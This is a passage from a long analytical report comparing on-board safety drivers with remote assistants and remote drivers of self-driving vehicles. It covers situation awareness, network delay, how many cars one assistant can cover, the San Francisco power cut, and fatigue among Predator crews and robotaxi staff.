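Five or six seconds is probably close to the minimum, because the participants had practised, knew that a clip was coming, and faced the same four options every time. Mutzenich and her colleagues had also thrown out 22 of their 90 clips because the right answer was contentious. This was sensible, since they needed to mark the answers, but a real car is likely to request help in exactly those contentious scenes. People at the monitor also got about one in twelve wrong when the researchers all agreed on the answer, which is a little worrying.

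People take longer to understand a scene when they have to know more about it. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of a three-lane road. Viewers needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions of the other cars well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' speeds relative to their own. Scholtz and colleagues (2004) ran field trials in which semi-autonomous vehicles crossed rough ground and called a remote operator when they got stuck. The operator took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not report a reason.

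The time an assistant needs therefore depends a great deal on the question. Choosing a direction for a parked car takes seconds, while finding out why a machine has stopped can take minutes. Precise questions from the software will save the assistant time, although the assistant in Austin answered a precise question about the school bus incorrectly.

Mutzenich also tested what people miss. In an online experiment, 94 drivers watched 16 clips filmed from a moving car and typed answers to three questions about each, one for each of Endsley's levels. They had to say, for example, what colour the traffic lights were, why they were waiting behind a blue car, or which way they were about to go. They got about half right. When Mutzenich counted only correct answers given with confidence, scores fell by more than a quarter, so some of the right answers were probably guesses.

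Half is a low score, but nobody asked people in the car the same questions. They might have done better, since they would have felt the turns and had a wider view, but they might also have forgotten the colour of a light that no longer mattered. The experiment shows that people watching video can't report much of what happened, but not how much more a driver could report.

Half of the clips included a small rear-view picture in the corner, and people did slightly worse with it. Adding sound made no difference. None of the questions was about anything behind the car or anything that people could only hear, so in this test the extra information could distract people but not help them. The results are therefore not a good reason to take mirrors or microphones away from remote staff. The warehouse operators had a use for sound and missed it when they lost it.

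### What cameras can show that a windscreen cannot

Remote overseers also have some advantages. A roof camera has no windscreen pillar in its way, unlike the human driver Exponent imagined in its analysis of the Cruise crash. A person at a desk can look behind the vehicle without twisting round. In the warehouse, one operator avoided reversing the pallet jack while standing on it because looking over his shoulder hurt. At the desk, the view switched whenever he changed direction, so he could drive either way as if facing forwards. Remote staff can also replay the last few minutes or, if the system allows it, see what another of the company's vehicles saw further up the road.

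Remote overseers need not look from the vehicle's position. Roadside cameras can show a junction from above, and a computer can build a similar picture from sensor data. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such views help. Thirty-seven drivers acted as remote assistants to a simulated shuttle bus that had to turn left across a busy junction after losing its signal from the traffic lights. They watched the oncoming traffic and pressed a button when they thought there was a safe gap.

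Each participant made 24 turns. They saw the junction from the driver's position, from above and behind the bus, or from a camera pointing straight down. Fog cut visibility to 25 metres in half of the turns. The display also drew boxes around the relevant road users in half of the turns, as if the bus's sensors had detected them.

In fog, the collision rates were as follows.

| View | Without boxes | With boxes |
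|---|---|---|
| From the driver's position | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| From above and behind | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Straight down | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Schrank and colleagues describe the collision rate as a share of turns, but it reached 1.5 for some participants, so the researchers probably counted more than one collision in some turns. The average in clear weather was 0.11, so the boxes removed nearly all the harm the fog had done. They also removed the differences between the views. People took 28.3 seconds to decide with the boxes and 23.5 seconds without them. They may have been waiting until they had checked everyone on the screen.

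Schrank and colleagues found no overall advantage for any of the three cameras, apart from a small difference in decision times. They concluded that the choice of camera hardly matters as long as people can see the relevant traffic. None of the cameras showed everything. The one pointing straight down showed pedestrians while they were still almost 16 metres behind the bus, whereas the one at the driver's position showed them only once they were nearly 8 metres ahead. However, the driver's view showed oncoming traffic from 116 metres away, compared with 70 metres for the downward camera.

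The boxes are the best argument here for the remote view, because a person looking through an ordinary windscreen in that fog wouldn't have them. But a car could show them to a safety driver on a display. Detection was also easier in the simulation than it would be for real sensors, which can struggle in fog. A crash had no consequences for the participants, so some of them may have turned even when it felt unsafe, as Schrank and colleagues note.

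Extra cameras can also mislead. Yanco and Drury (2004) describe a robot rescue competition in which an operator turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. Thinking he was looking straight ahead, he drove the robot into the crowd. People rarely make that mistake with their own heads, because they can feel which way their necks are turned. In the warehouse, the main picture once lagged by three or four seconds, and the operator kept steering by it while the other cameras showed the pallet jack heading into the racks.

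The remote view therefore seems most useful when the vehicle is stopped or moving very slowly and there is time to look around. A remote assistant can check whether anyone is standing beside the car, find a way out of a blocked street or judge whether a gap is wide enough. The view is much less useful for spotting a brief hazard that nobody has pointed out, since the overseer must already be looking at the right picture to see it.

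### Can a remote overseer simply take over the job?

In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the industry has been too optimistic in assuming that remote staff can easily replace people in the vehicle. They note that some business plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. They consider the remote task fundamentally different, with poorer situation awareness, a heavier workload and less ability to step in promptly. They want designers and regulators to ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, not just whether it is possible.

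The experiments leave little doubt that remote oversight is a different job from oversight on board, though they support the rest of this argument less well. A remote overseer has fewer cues, has to manage several views and may need many seconds to understand a new scene. A company that planned to give a safety driver's duties to someone at a desk, with no other changes, would be ignoring these differences.

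To show that remote overseers do the job worse, and by how much, researchers would have to give people in both positions the same task and count the hazards they missed. Mutzenich compared a headset with a monitor and one set of video feeds with another. Schrank and colleagues compared three cameras. Neither included an on-board group in those tests. The warehouse trial put the same people in both positions, but it had only five participants and measured how long their work took, not how many hazards they noticed.

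This matters less for policy than it might seem. Bogg and colleagues are right to be cautious, because a company that removes the safety driver ought to show that the replacement works, rather than leave critics to prove that it fails. A sensible way to start is to study what the safety driver does. *Remote operation of CAVs*, from the British transport laboratory TRL, first examines what safety drivers and test assistants do inside trial vehicles, to identify the technical challenges of managing without them.

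### Watching from the start or joining halfway

In the example of the ball, the assistant did not know that children were playing behind the van. The safety driver and the remote supervisor both knew because they had been watching. Endsley describes situation awareness as something that people build up during a task, and an overseer who joins halfway has had no chance to do so. This difference depends on whether an overseer has been watching continuously, so it can arise even between two people in the same room.

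An overseer inside the car can also lose track of the road. The safety driver in Tempe was in the best position to see it, but she was looking down and had about one second to catch up. Experiments with private drivers show that catching up takes time even when every cue is available. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers on real roads took about three seconds on average to take over from the car's software. Mok and colleagues (2017) found that people who had been playing on a tablet needed five to eight seconds.

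Those times are similar to the five or six seconds that Mutzenich measured at a monitor, but the tasks were too different for a proper comparison, since taking the wheel of a moving car is harder than choosing a direction for a parked one. People sitting in the car clearly still need time to catch up after looking away, though probably less than remote assistants do. A distracted driver still knows roughly how fast the car is going, what sort of road it is on and whether it is raining. A remote assistant who takes the next request from a pool may have been looking at a different city a minute earlier.

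Microphones, wider screens and boxes drawn around pedestrians help an assistant who is far away, but they don't show one who joins late what has just happened. A replay of the previous ten seconds would have shown the children on the green, though it would have taken ten seconds to watch, or a little less at higher speed. That delay is acceptable if the taxi is waiting at the kerb, but not if it is still moving.

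The surest way for a remote overseer to know what happened earlier in a journey is to watch one car throughout, but a company that arranged this would save little on staff. A remote assistant who replaces a safety driver is therefore usually outside the car and has also not watched the whole journey, so distance does not explain everything the assistant fails to notice. To measure the effect of distance alone, researchers would have to compare a safety driver with a remote supervisor who had watched the same journey from the beginning.

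## How quickly can each intervene, and how many machines can one person cover?

To intervene in time, an overseer must notice a hazard, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the vehicle must then respond. Distance lengthens some of these five steps far more than others.

| Step | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the hazard directly | Sees it once the picture arrives | Learns of it only if the software asks, and after any wait in a queue |
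| Understand | Has watched the whole approach | Has watched it too, with fewer cues | Starts with an unfamiliar scene |
| Decide | Chooses what to do | The same | The same |
| Act | Brakes or steers | Does so on replica controls, with less feel | Clicks an answer or draws a path |
| Vehicle responds | Almost at once | Once the command arrives | Once the answer arrives and the software has checked it |

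For a remote driver, the data link adds time to the first step and the last. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, a total delay of 250 milliseconds makes a car travel an extra 3.9 metres before the brakes come on. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, the extra distance is 7.8 metres.

The extra distance is shorter than the 23 metres or so that the car covers during a driver's own reaction time of 1.5 seconds, but it matters because the car covers it at full speed. Suppose a driver on board and a remote driver react equally fast, and both brake as hard as Tempe police found possible on the road where the Uber car crashed. Where the first car stops, the remotely driven one is still doing about 19 mph with the shorter delay and about 26 mph with the longer one.

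### Why the software keeps the brake

A remote assistant would be much too slow to prevent a crash like that. In its letter to Markey, Waymo put the average time between a car's request and the answer at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the assistant's thinking. A car at 35 mph covers 47 metres in three seconds. Waymo and Zoox told the senator that they leave collision avoidance to the software.

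A faster network would not change this much, because the assistant accounts for most of those seconds. Software can start braking sooner than a person on board. The case for a human with a brake pedal is that the software may not recognise the hazard at all, as in Tempe.

Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than remote assistance, and Waymo says this is why it doesn't use remote driving. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Cummings and colleagues, who thought it unsafe to make a remote operator take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. They would limit takeovers to vehicles travelling below 10 mph or already pulled over. Tesla's limit for its remote drivers is also 10 mph. At that speed, a vehicle travels 2.2 metres during a half-second delay, which is tolerable on an open street but not beside a parked car.

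The link to a remote overseer can also fail completely, whereas a safety driver on board can brake without one. If the link fails, Aurora's lorries are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes a car can reach the roadside without help. The objection is a good one when a car has requested help because it is stuck, since it will probably stay where it is.

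### Safety drivers who correct remote drivers

Vay, a company based in Berlin, runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. While its remote drivers in Las Vegas are training, a safety driver sits in the car and can overrule them with the pedals or the steering wheel. The safety driver is overseeing a distant human rather than software, so this is a rare case in which someone on board and someone at a distance can both control the same car.

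Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 14,292 km of this training by 25 remote drivers between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees said aloud what they were about to do. The safety driver took over if a trainee did something else, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation. The researchers studied 183 of these interventions, one for every 78 km.

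Interventions became rarer with practice. The rate fell most steeply in the first 400 km, then levelled off. Trainees averaged about 11 mph in their first 200 km and 14 mph after that, so the drop was not simply due to more cautious driving.

In 38% of cases, the trainee failed to respond properly to another road user or an obstacle. In 22%, the car was about to leave its lane, usually to the left, and in 19% the trainee was braking too late for a stop sign or a traffic light. Among trainees with less than 200 km of experience, 93% of those who braked too late had seen the sign or light, called it out and decided to stop, but misjudged the braking.

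Hans and Adamy suggest that the cause is the missing feel of the car, which Vay partly replaces with a display of the braking force. The remote drivers' accounts fit this. In a companion paper, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 11 of the 19 who answered a questionnaire named braking as a challenge. One driver with over 3,000 km of experience wrote that "it's second nature now to know when to start feathering the brakes". The companion paper also rates the severity of each intervention. Most concerned minor violations or situations in which other road users would have had to react, but not in an emergency, and only two involved a significant chance of damage to the car.

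The true rate of interventions must have been higher than one per 78 km, because the researchers filtered their data heavily. They left out interventions caused by another road user's bad driving or by a technical failure, which presumably excludes failures of the link, a problem peculiar to remote driving. They also counted only drives in daylight and dry weather, on streets with a limit of 35 mph or less and a reliable connection. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department, so he was studying his employer's product.

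Changes in who was driving may also have affected the learning curve. All 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 km, but only 18 drove beyond that and 16 beyond 500 km. If the weaker ones dropped out, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything. Learning still seems the likelier explanation for most of the fall, given how new the task was. But the study had no comparison group driving an unfamiliar car from its own front seat. Those drivers would also have made more mistakes at first, so the study is better evidence that remote drivers need practice than that distance makes them worse.

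### What the companies disclose

Markey's office asked seven companies how long signals take to travel between their vehicles and their remote staff. It published the answers in March 2026.

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to desk, 80 back | Not reported |
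| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 overseas | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |

Most of these delays are one-way, but a remote driver has to wait for signals to travel both ways. Motional's delays add up to 380 milliseconds, during which a car at 35 mph would travel 5.9 metres. However, Motional does not allow remote driving, and its cars are usually stopped or moving very slowly when they request help.

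Markey's office cites an experiment by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarizes the experiment and reports that a delay of 150 milliseconds did no significant harm. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in difficult tasks, such as steering between traffic cones, but often coped in simple or slow ones.

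Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran a newer experiment in which 25 people drove a simulated car past roadworks, pedestrians and rolling obstacles. Even at its best, their system took 413 milliseconds to show a driver the effect of turning the wheel. They then added 100 or 300 milliseconds. With the longer delay, people corrected their steering more often and crashed about twice as often, but there were so few crashes that the difference in crashes could easily be chance. They emphasise changes in heart rate as a sign of strain, but their published figures contradict each other because they link the longer delay to both a faster pulse and longer gaps between heartbeats. Nobody in the experiment drove over a fast link, so it doesn't show how people would drive with one.

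Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to permit remote driving, but it gave no figures for delay. This is the most serious gap in the table, because delay matters more to Tesla's remote drivers than to the other companies' assistants. Tesla did say that its system checks connection quality before accepting commands.

Some of the companies explained why they would not say how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently and that comparisons could mislead. Waymo called the numbers trade secrets, but said that requests per mile had fallen over time. Motional disclosed only what its requests were about, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% now. The commercial reasons are understandable, but outsiders cannot work out how many vehicles one person could safely cover without knowing how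 often the vehicles need help.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill to set standards for delay and reporting.

### How many cars can one assistant cover?

A remote assistant can cover several cars because each one spends most of its time driving without help. People who study the control of robots estimate the maximum with a figure called fan-out:

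fan-out = (time a machine can run alone ÷ time each request takes) + 1

The first part is the number of other machines the person can help while one machine runs alone, and the "+ 1" is that machine itself. If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten robots.

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. It has not published how often the cars send requests for help or how long each one takes to handle, so the following numbers are invented to show how the estimate works.

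If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once in an ordinary hour and occupies an assistant for 30 seconds, it runs alone for 3,570 seconds between requests. Dividing by 30 and adding one gives a fan-out of 120 cars per assistant, so the fleet keeps 25 assistants busy.

In a hypothetical blackout, the traffic lights fail in a city with 800 of the 3,000 cars, and each of those 800 now needs help every five minutes. They drive unaided for only 270 seconds between requests, so the fan-out falls to 10 cars per assistant, and they need 80 assistants. The other 2,200 cars still need about 18.

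In this illustration, 70 assistants would be idle for more than half of an ordinary hour but far too few for the blackout. If 18 of them kept serving the other cities, 52 would remain for the 800 cars. The queue would level off because waiting cars send no new requests, but cars would then wait a little over two and a half minutes on average, many of them at junctions.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that requests never overlap and that an assistant can switch instantly from one scene to the next. Some requests will coincide even on a quiet day, so a company needs spare staff to keep the wait short. The number depends mostly on demand in the busiest hour, which an average such as one assistant per 43 cars does not show.

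### The San Francisco power cut

Something like the second illustration happened on 20 December 2025, when almost a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sent an assistant a request to confirm that it could go, then waited for the answer.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and assistants took longer to reply, which left some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot faster than before.

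Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings evidently went well, but a car that blocks a junction for several minutes can hold up many others.

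At the dark junctions, the cars that sent confirmation requests waited until they received confirmation. Waymo's statement that its software resolves most requests before an assistant answers may still be true of requests in general. But the requests that stop the car matter most for staffing, and an average over all requests gives little information about them.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, because the suspension came almost six hours after the first traffic lights went dark and nearly an hour after the surge in requests. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

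Waymo's other main remedy is to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Each car can then run alone for longer, so the same staff can cover more cars. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution. The risk of dropping many of them depends on how often assistants stopped a car from crossing at a bad moment, which Waymo has not published.

More assistants might not have cleared the streets as quickly as the arithmetic suggests. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who takes the next request from a pool would not necessarily know which car is blocking the others.

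If every car had carried a safety driver, none would have had to queue for permission. The drivers would still have sat in traffic jams, but each could have judged the junction in front of them. Having one person per vehicle helps most when many vehicles get into difficulty at once, which is when a remote pool is weakest.

### Four requests at once

Colley and colleagues tested how well one person can guide several cars at once. Twenty-three people aged 18 to 28, none with experience of remote control, guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One, two, three or four cars needed help at the same moment, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions.

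Participants drew the car's path with the mouse, placed points for the car to follow, or picked from paths that the software suggested. With every method, they did worse when they had more cars. They left more requests unfinished, kept cars waiting longer and rated their workload higher, at 9.5 on a 20-point scale with four cars compared with 5.5 with one.

The method of guiding the cars also mattered. With four cars, people who drew paths left far more requests unfinished than people who picked from suggested paths. A likely reason is that drawing took more actions. Guiding one car through the roadworks at the normal zoom took at least ten separate drawings or seven sets of points, but only three choices between suggested paths. Fewer actions shorten each request, which raises the fan-out.

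So a company can increase the number of cars per assistant by having the software do more of the planning, but this works only when the software can find a good path and just needs someone to choose or approve it. If the software misinterprets the scene, it will suggest bad paths, and an assistant with three other cars waiting may not check them carefully enough to reject them. The experiment did not test this risk because the suggested paths were sound.

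Colley and colleagues also left out network delay, and each participant tried each combination only once. Professionals would probably manage better than novices. Even so, the results are a reason not to plan for average demand. The experimenters built their system for up to seven requests at once but tested no more than four, because their trials showed that four was already very demanding.

### What only a person on board can do

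Faster links and larger teams don't help with a task that needs someone at the vehicle. For example, roughly 60 stops in San Francisco ended in manual retrieval, although some of those cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo knows of two cars that police, fire or other emergency staff had to move.

Tesla says it permits remote driving partly to avoid such waits. But a remote driver needs a working link, working cameras and a car that still responds to electronic commands. If the driving computer has crashed, a safety driver can often take the wheel and drive away. If the motor has failed too, the safety driver may be able to get help pushing the car to the kerb, or at least warn the traffic behind. A safety monitor in the passenger seat can do less, but can also get out and warn people.

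Passengers may need physical help that remote staff cannot give. When a Waymo trip is interrupted, support staff contact the riders through the car, and riders can call them from the screen or the app. Tesla's remote staff can also unlock the doors. This is enough for someone who is worried or unsure where to get out, but not for someone who has collapsed, or who uses a wheelchair and cannot leave without assistance. A person on board can start first aid while the ambulance is on its way.

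If a car catches fire, remote staff can stop it, unlock it, tell everyone to get out and call the fire service. An overseer on board might smell the smoke before any detector reacts, pull a passenger clear and put out a small fire. A hand-held extinguisher can't put out a burning drive battery, so in that case the overseer can help most by getting people away. Firefighters can usually reach a car in a city within minutes, but a ship's crew in mid-ocean have to fight the fire themselves. A ship with nobody on board depends on its fixed firefighting equipment.

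## How do boredom and fatigue differ between the cab and the control room?

An overseer may work a whole shift without a problem, and on another day have only seconds to notice one. People are bad at this kind of watching. The longer they watch for a rare event, the less likely they are to detect it, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Automation complacency, the reduced checking that the NTSB saw in the Tempe driver, is separate from the vigilance decrement. The decrement sets in during a single watch, and a break helps to reverse it. Complacency can build up over weeks of good performance by the system, so even a well-rested overseer may start a shift with it.

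### Why a reliable machine is harder to watch

Suppose a safety driver covers 100 miles a day. If the software makes a serious mistake every 10 miles, the driver has to step in about ten times a day and so has a strong reason to keep watching. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, the driver has to step in about once in 100 working days.

Bainbridge (1983) called this kind of problem an irony of automation. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to test driving, where better software leads people to pay less attention to the road and leaves them less ready to take over. Because drivers of late-stage prototypes have the least to do, the paper warns against industry guidance that they may need less specialised training.

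Better software can still make a supervised car safer, even if its driver misses a larger share of the mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first driver misses one mistake in 100 and the second misses half of them. The first car then has an uncorrected mistake every 1,000 miles, and the second has one every 20,000. The second car is much safer, but its driver contributes far less to that safety. A company that expects its drivers to keep catching 99% of mistakes as the software improves will overestimate how safe its cars are.

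In a trial in 2012 and 2013, Google had employees from outside its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, supervise the software on freeways. They had two hours of training and knew that cameras were recording them. Some used their phones or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and some fell asleep. Every participant was clearly inattentive at least once. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but only 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes.

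Attention probably declined during the drives. Longer sessions leave more time for a lapse, so some difference would appear even if the risk per minute stayed constant, but the long sessions would then have had to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce a gap this large. People may also have saved phone use for longer journeys.

Employees in Waymo's trial fell asleep at the wheel on a freeway, even though they could have died. Waymo cites the trial as one reason it set out to build cars that need no human supervision. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such cars, and it has not published how many people took part. But it had little to gain from admitting that its own staff fell asleep, which makes the account more credible.

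### Three ways to get tired

People can become tired from lost sleep, from having too much to do, or from having too little. Losing sleep or working at hours when the body expects to sleep affects an overseer whatever the task. Overload might affect a remote assistant who has to guide four cars at once. Underload can make a safety driver drowsy on an empty road. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) calls this passive fatigue. The study used monotonous laps on a test track to bring it on and examined whether conversation with a voice assistant helps.

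An overloaded assistant needs fewer cars or more colleagues, while a bored driver needs something to do. A short break can help both, but it can't replace a night's sleep. A quiet road is also harder to watch after a bad night, because the effects of boredom and poor sleep add up.

According to Favaro and colleagues, vigilance can drop well before a person feels sleepy. People who notice they are drowsy often look for stimulation, which may then distract them. They might turn to a phone, as the safety driver in Tempe did.

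A remote pilot can have too little and too much to do in the same shift. Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft* describes long quiet stretches of navigation and monitoring broken by short busy periods such as take-off, landing and the mission itself. One pilot he quotes wanted a second person because "sometimes you're drowning in information".

### Keeping a safety driver alert

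Waymo's framework recommends how a company could manage fatigue among safety drivers. It does not record what Waymo does, and it gives no maximum shift length.

One recommendation is to point a camera at the driver and use software to look for signs of drowsiness, such as slow blinking. If the software detects any, it sounds a tone, shakes the seat or flashes a light, and sends the video to several people elsewhere. They rate the driver on a five-point scale without knowing whether the software raised an alarm. A driver whose eyes close for two seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel 40 metres, would rate as "very drowsy".

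The people who rate the videos also do monotonous work and could miss things for the same reasons as the driver. But they check each driver periodically instead of watching one continuously, which should make it easier to stay attentive.

Favaro and colleagues also recommend giving the driver small tasks. If the driver has not interacted with the car for a while, the car might prompt them with a question about the driving conditions, which they answer with a button on the steering wheel. After a second missed task, support staff may call the driver or suggest a break. The timing can vary so experienced drivers don't learn to expect the question. Earlier research found that such tasks improve alertness only briefly, so the car has to repeat them.

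Railways have long used a simpler version, in which a train driver holds down a pedal or presses a button at intervals to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) reviews early studies in which drivers learned to do this automatically, even when they had lost track of their surroundings. A question about the road is probably harder to answer without looking at it, but a driver who can answer one is not necessarily watching for the next hazard.

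Waymo's framework relies partly on drivers' own judgement to decide when they need a break. They rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and a rating of six or more suggests that they should take one. Employers can also move a tired driver to other work for the day. Favaro and colleagues want to keep the ratings out of performance assessments, because drivers who expect a penalty will say they are alert.

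They are sceptical about relying on a second person in the car, which was Uber's response to the Tempe crash. A colleague in the next seat faces forwards, so can't see the driver's face well, and may also be busy or drowsy. Waymo's drivers said they took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report one they felt close to. They also timed their breaks to suit the other person, and some relied on that person to notice their tiredness.

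Waymo saves money if one driver is enough, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the reasons are specific and plausible. They also don't contradict the NTSB's view that removing Uber's second crew member took away a safeguard, because a colleague sitting beside the driver can easily see a phone in the driver's hand but not slow blinking. Pride led some drivers to hide their tiredness from each other, even though they shared the danger of a crash.

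Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures need more study in this kind of work. Their explanation of why drivers tire is therefore better supported than any claim about how much the measures help.

### Predator crews in Nevada

Remote crews should find fatigue easier to manage, because someone else can take over the console while the aircraft keeps flying. The US defence department's 2005 plan for unmanned aircraft concluded that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance". However, a Predator squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada did not find fatigue easier to manage.

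*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators, who run the aircraft's cameras. They were supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock from Nevada. Nearly half scored above 10 on a 24-point sleepiness scale, a level at which specialists become concerned about job performance. About 40% reported a moderate or high chance of dozing off at the control station "during a period of high boredom".

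Merlin's slides slightly overstate these results. They describe all 66 respondents as pilots and state that nearly half suffered fatigue that impaired their performance, but the survey measured how sleepy people were in daily life, not how well they flew. It also asked how likely they were to doze during a boring period, not how often they had done so. Even so, 27 people thought they might well fall asleep while operating an armed aircraft, which is alarming.

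The squadron had already tried to reduce fatigue. After a survey in 2005, it began changing its pilots' shifts monthly instead of weekly and gave them three days off after every six worked. A year later, fatigue had not fallen. Tvaryanas and colleagues then simulated other schedules and found none that clearly improved on the new one.

They blamed a shortage of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, but the Air Force required 12. Because the crews worked at a distance, one could relieve another in mid-flight, but there were too few crews to give everyone enough time to recover.

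Working at night may also have made the crews less effective. Tvaryanas and colleagues cite a small study of Army drone crews by Barnes and Matz (1998), who found that people were worse at detecting targets and reacted more slowly at night. Night work is hard to avoid with a long-endurance aircraft, because somebody has to oversee it at every hour.

Boredom is harder to separate from lack of sleep in this survey. On one scale, pilots reported more mental fatigue than sensor operators, and Tvaryanas and colleagues suggest that the strain of prolonged monitoring could explain this. But the difference appeared in only one of their analyses, and everyone in the squadron was working shifts.

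### Hours and breaks for robotaxi staff

Senator Markey asked the seven self-driving companies how long their remote staff work and how they manage fatigue. Four gave their hours.

| Company | Hours | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, in the daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
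| Tesla | 7.5 hours at the desk, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including night shifts | Staff can log out when tired |

Nuro and Zoox described their fatigue measures only in general terms, and Motional's letter did not mention fatigue. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no federal standards govern remote assistance, so the companies can choose their remote assistants' hours. However, federal rules on working hours apply to safety drivers testing self-driving lorries.

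Aurora's 12-hour shifts look the most tiring, particularly at night, although its staff get more days off. Aurora also gives time off for fatigue and promises not to punish staff who report it. May Mobility has the most specific break rule, and its managers assess whether each assistant is fit to work before a shift. Tesla has software to detect inattention. None of the companies gave Markey figures on how often its staff are too tired to work.

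It is also hard to tell whether these workers are more likely to suffer from overload or boredom, because the companies won't disclose how often their vehicles need help. A 12-hour shift could consist of constant requests or long waits. The workload at Waymo probably varies a great deal, since the San Francisco power cut left its assistants with far more requests than usual.

The vigilance decrement should matter less to most robotaxi assistants than to the Predator crews, because the assistants answer requests instead of watching for rare events. They could still become complacent. If nearly every plan the cars propose is sound, an assistant may eventually approve a bad one without looking at it carefully.

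### Is it easier to stay alert on board?

There is only weak evidence that motion, changing scenery and danger keep a person on board awake. Favaro and colleagues list vibration among things that can make drivers drowsy. They also cite fatigue researchers who state that fatigue contributes to 15 to 20% of transport crashes, and most of the people operating those vehicles were presumably in danger themselves.

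Being in danger does little to prevent sleepiness, because people don't choose when to become sleepy. It could still motivate them to go to bed on time or ask for a break, which they have some control over. A bump or sudden braking may also wake a driver who has nodded off, though sometimes too late, while a person asleep at a desk depends on an alarm or a colleague to wake them.

The control room's clearest advantage is that a tired person can stop at once. When one of Waymo's assistants logs out, the system passes the work to someone else. A tired safety driver has to find somewhere to park, and if a break doesn't help, the company may have to send someone to collect the driver and the car. Quick replacement works only if enough colleagues are on duty, and the Predator squadron had too few.

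Remote work can also avoid some night shifts. When it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco, it is late afternoon or early evening in Manila, so a company with staff in both places could have the Manila staff cover American nights. Waymo has two centres in the Philippines but has not said that it schedules work this way, and one of its example shifts runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its US team handles all collisions and other complex events, so some of that team must still work at night.

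Finding out which position is more tiring would require giving people the same supervising task in both, with the same hours and breaks, and no such study has come to light. *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) offers the closest comparison. It covered 172 people and compared a Predator squadron with one that flew the E-3B Sentry, a large radar aircraft with its crew on board. The Predator squadron scored as more tired on four of the five questionnaires, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The two squadrons reported similar amounts of sleep.

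The mechanics in the Predator squadron were as tired as its flight crews, although they did not sit at the consoles. Thompson and Tvaryanas infer that the cause was probably organisational, such as workload or staffing. This fits the later finding that the squadron had too few crews. But all the Predator mechanics in the survey were deployed in Iraq, while everyone from the Sentry squadron was at home in Oklahoma. The mechanics may have been tired because of the deployment, in which case their answers are weak evidence about why the crews in Nevada were tired.

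## What harm reaches each kind of overseer?

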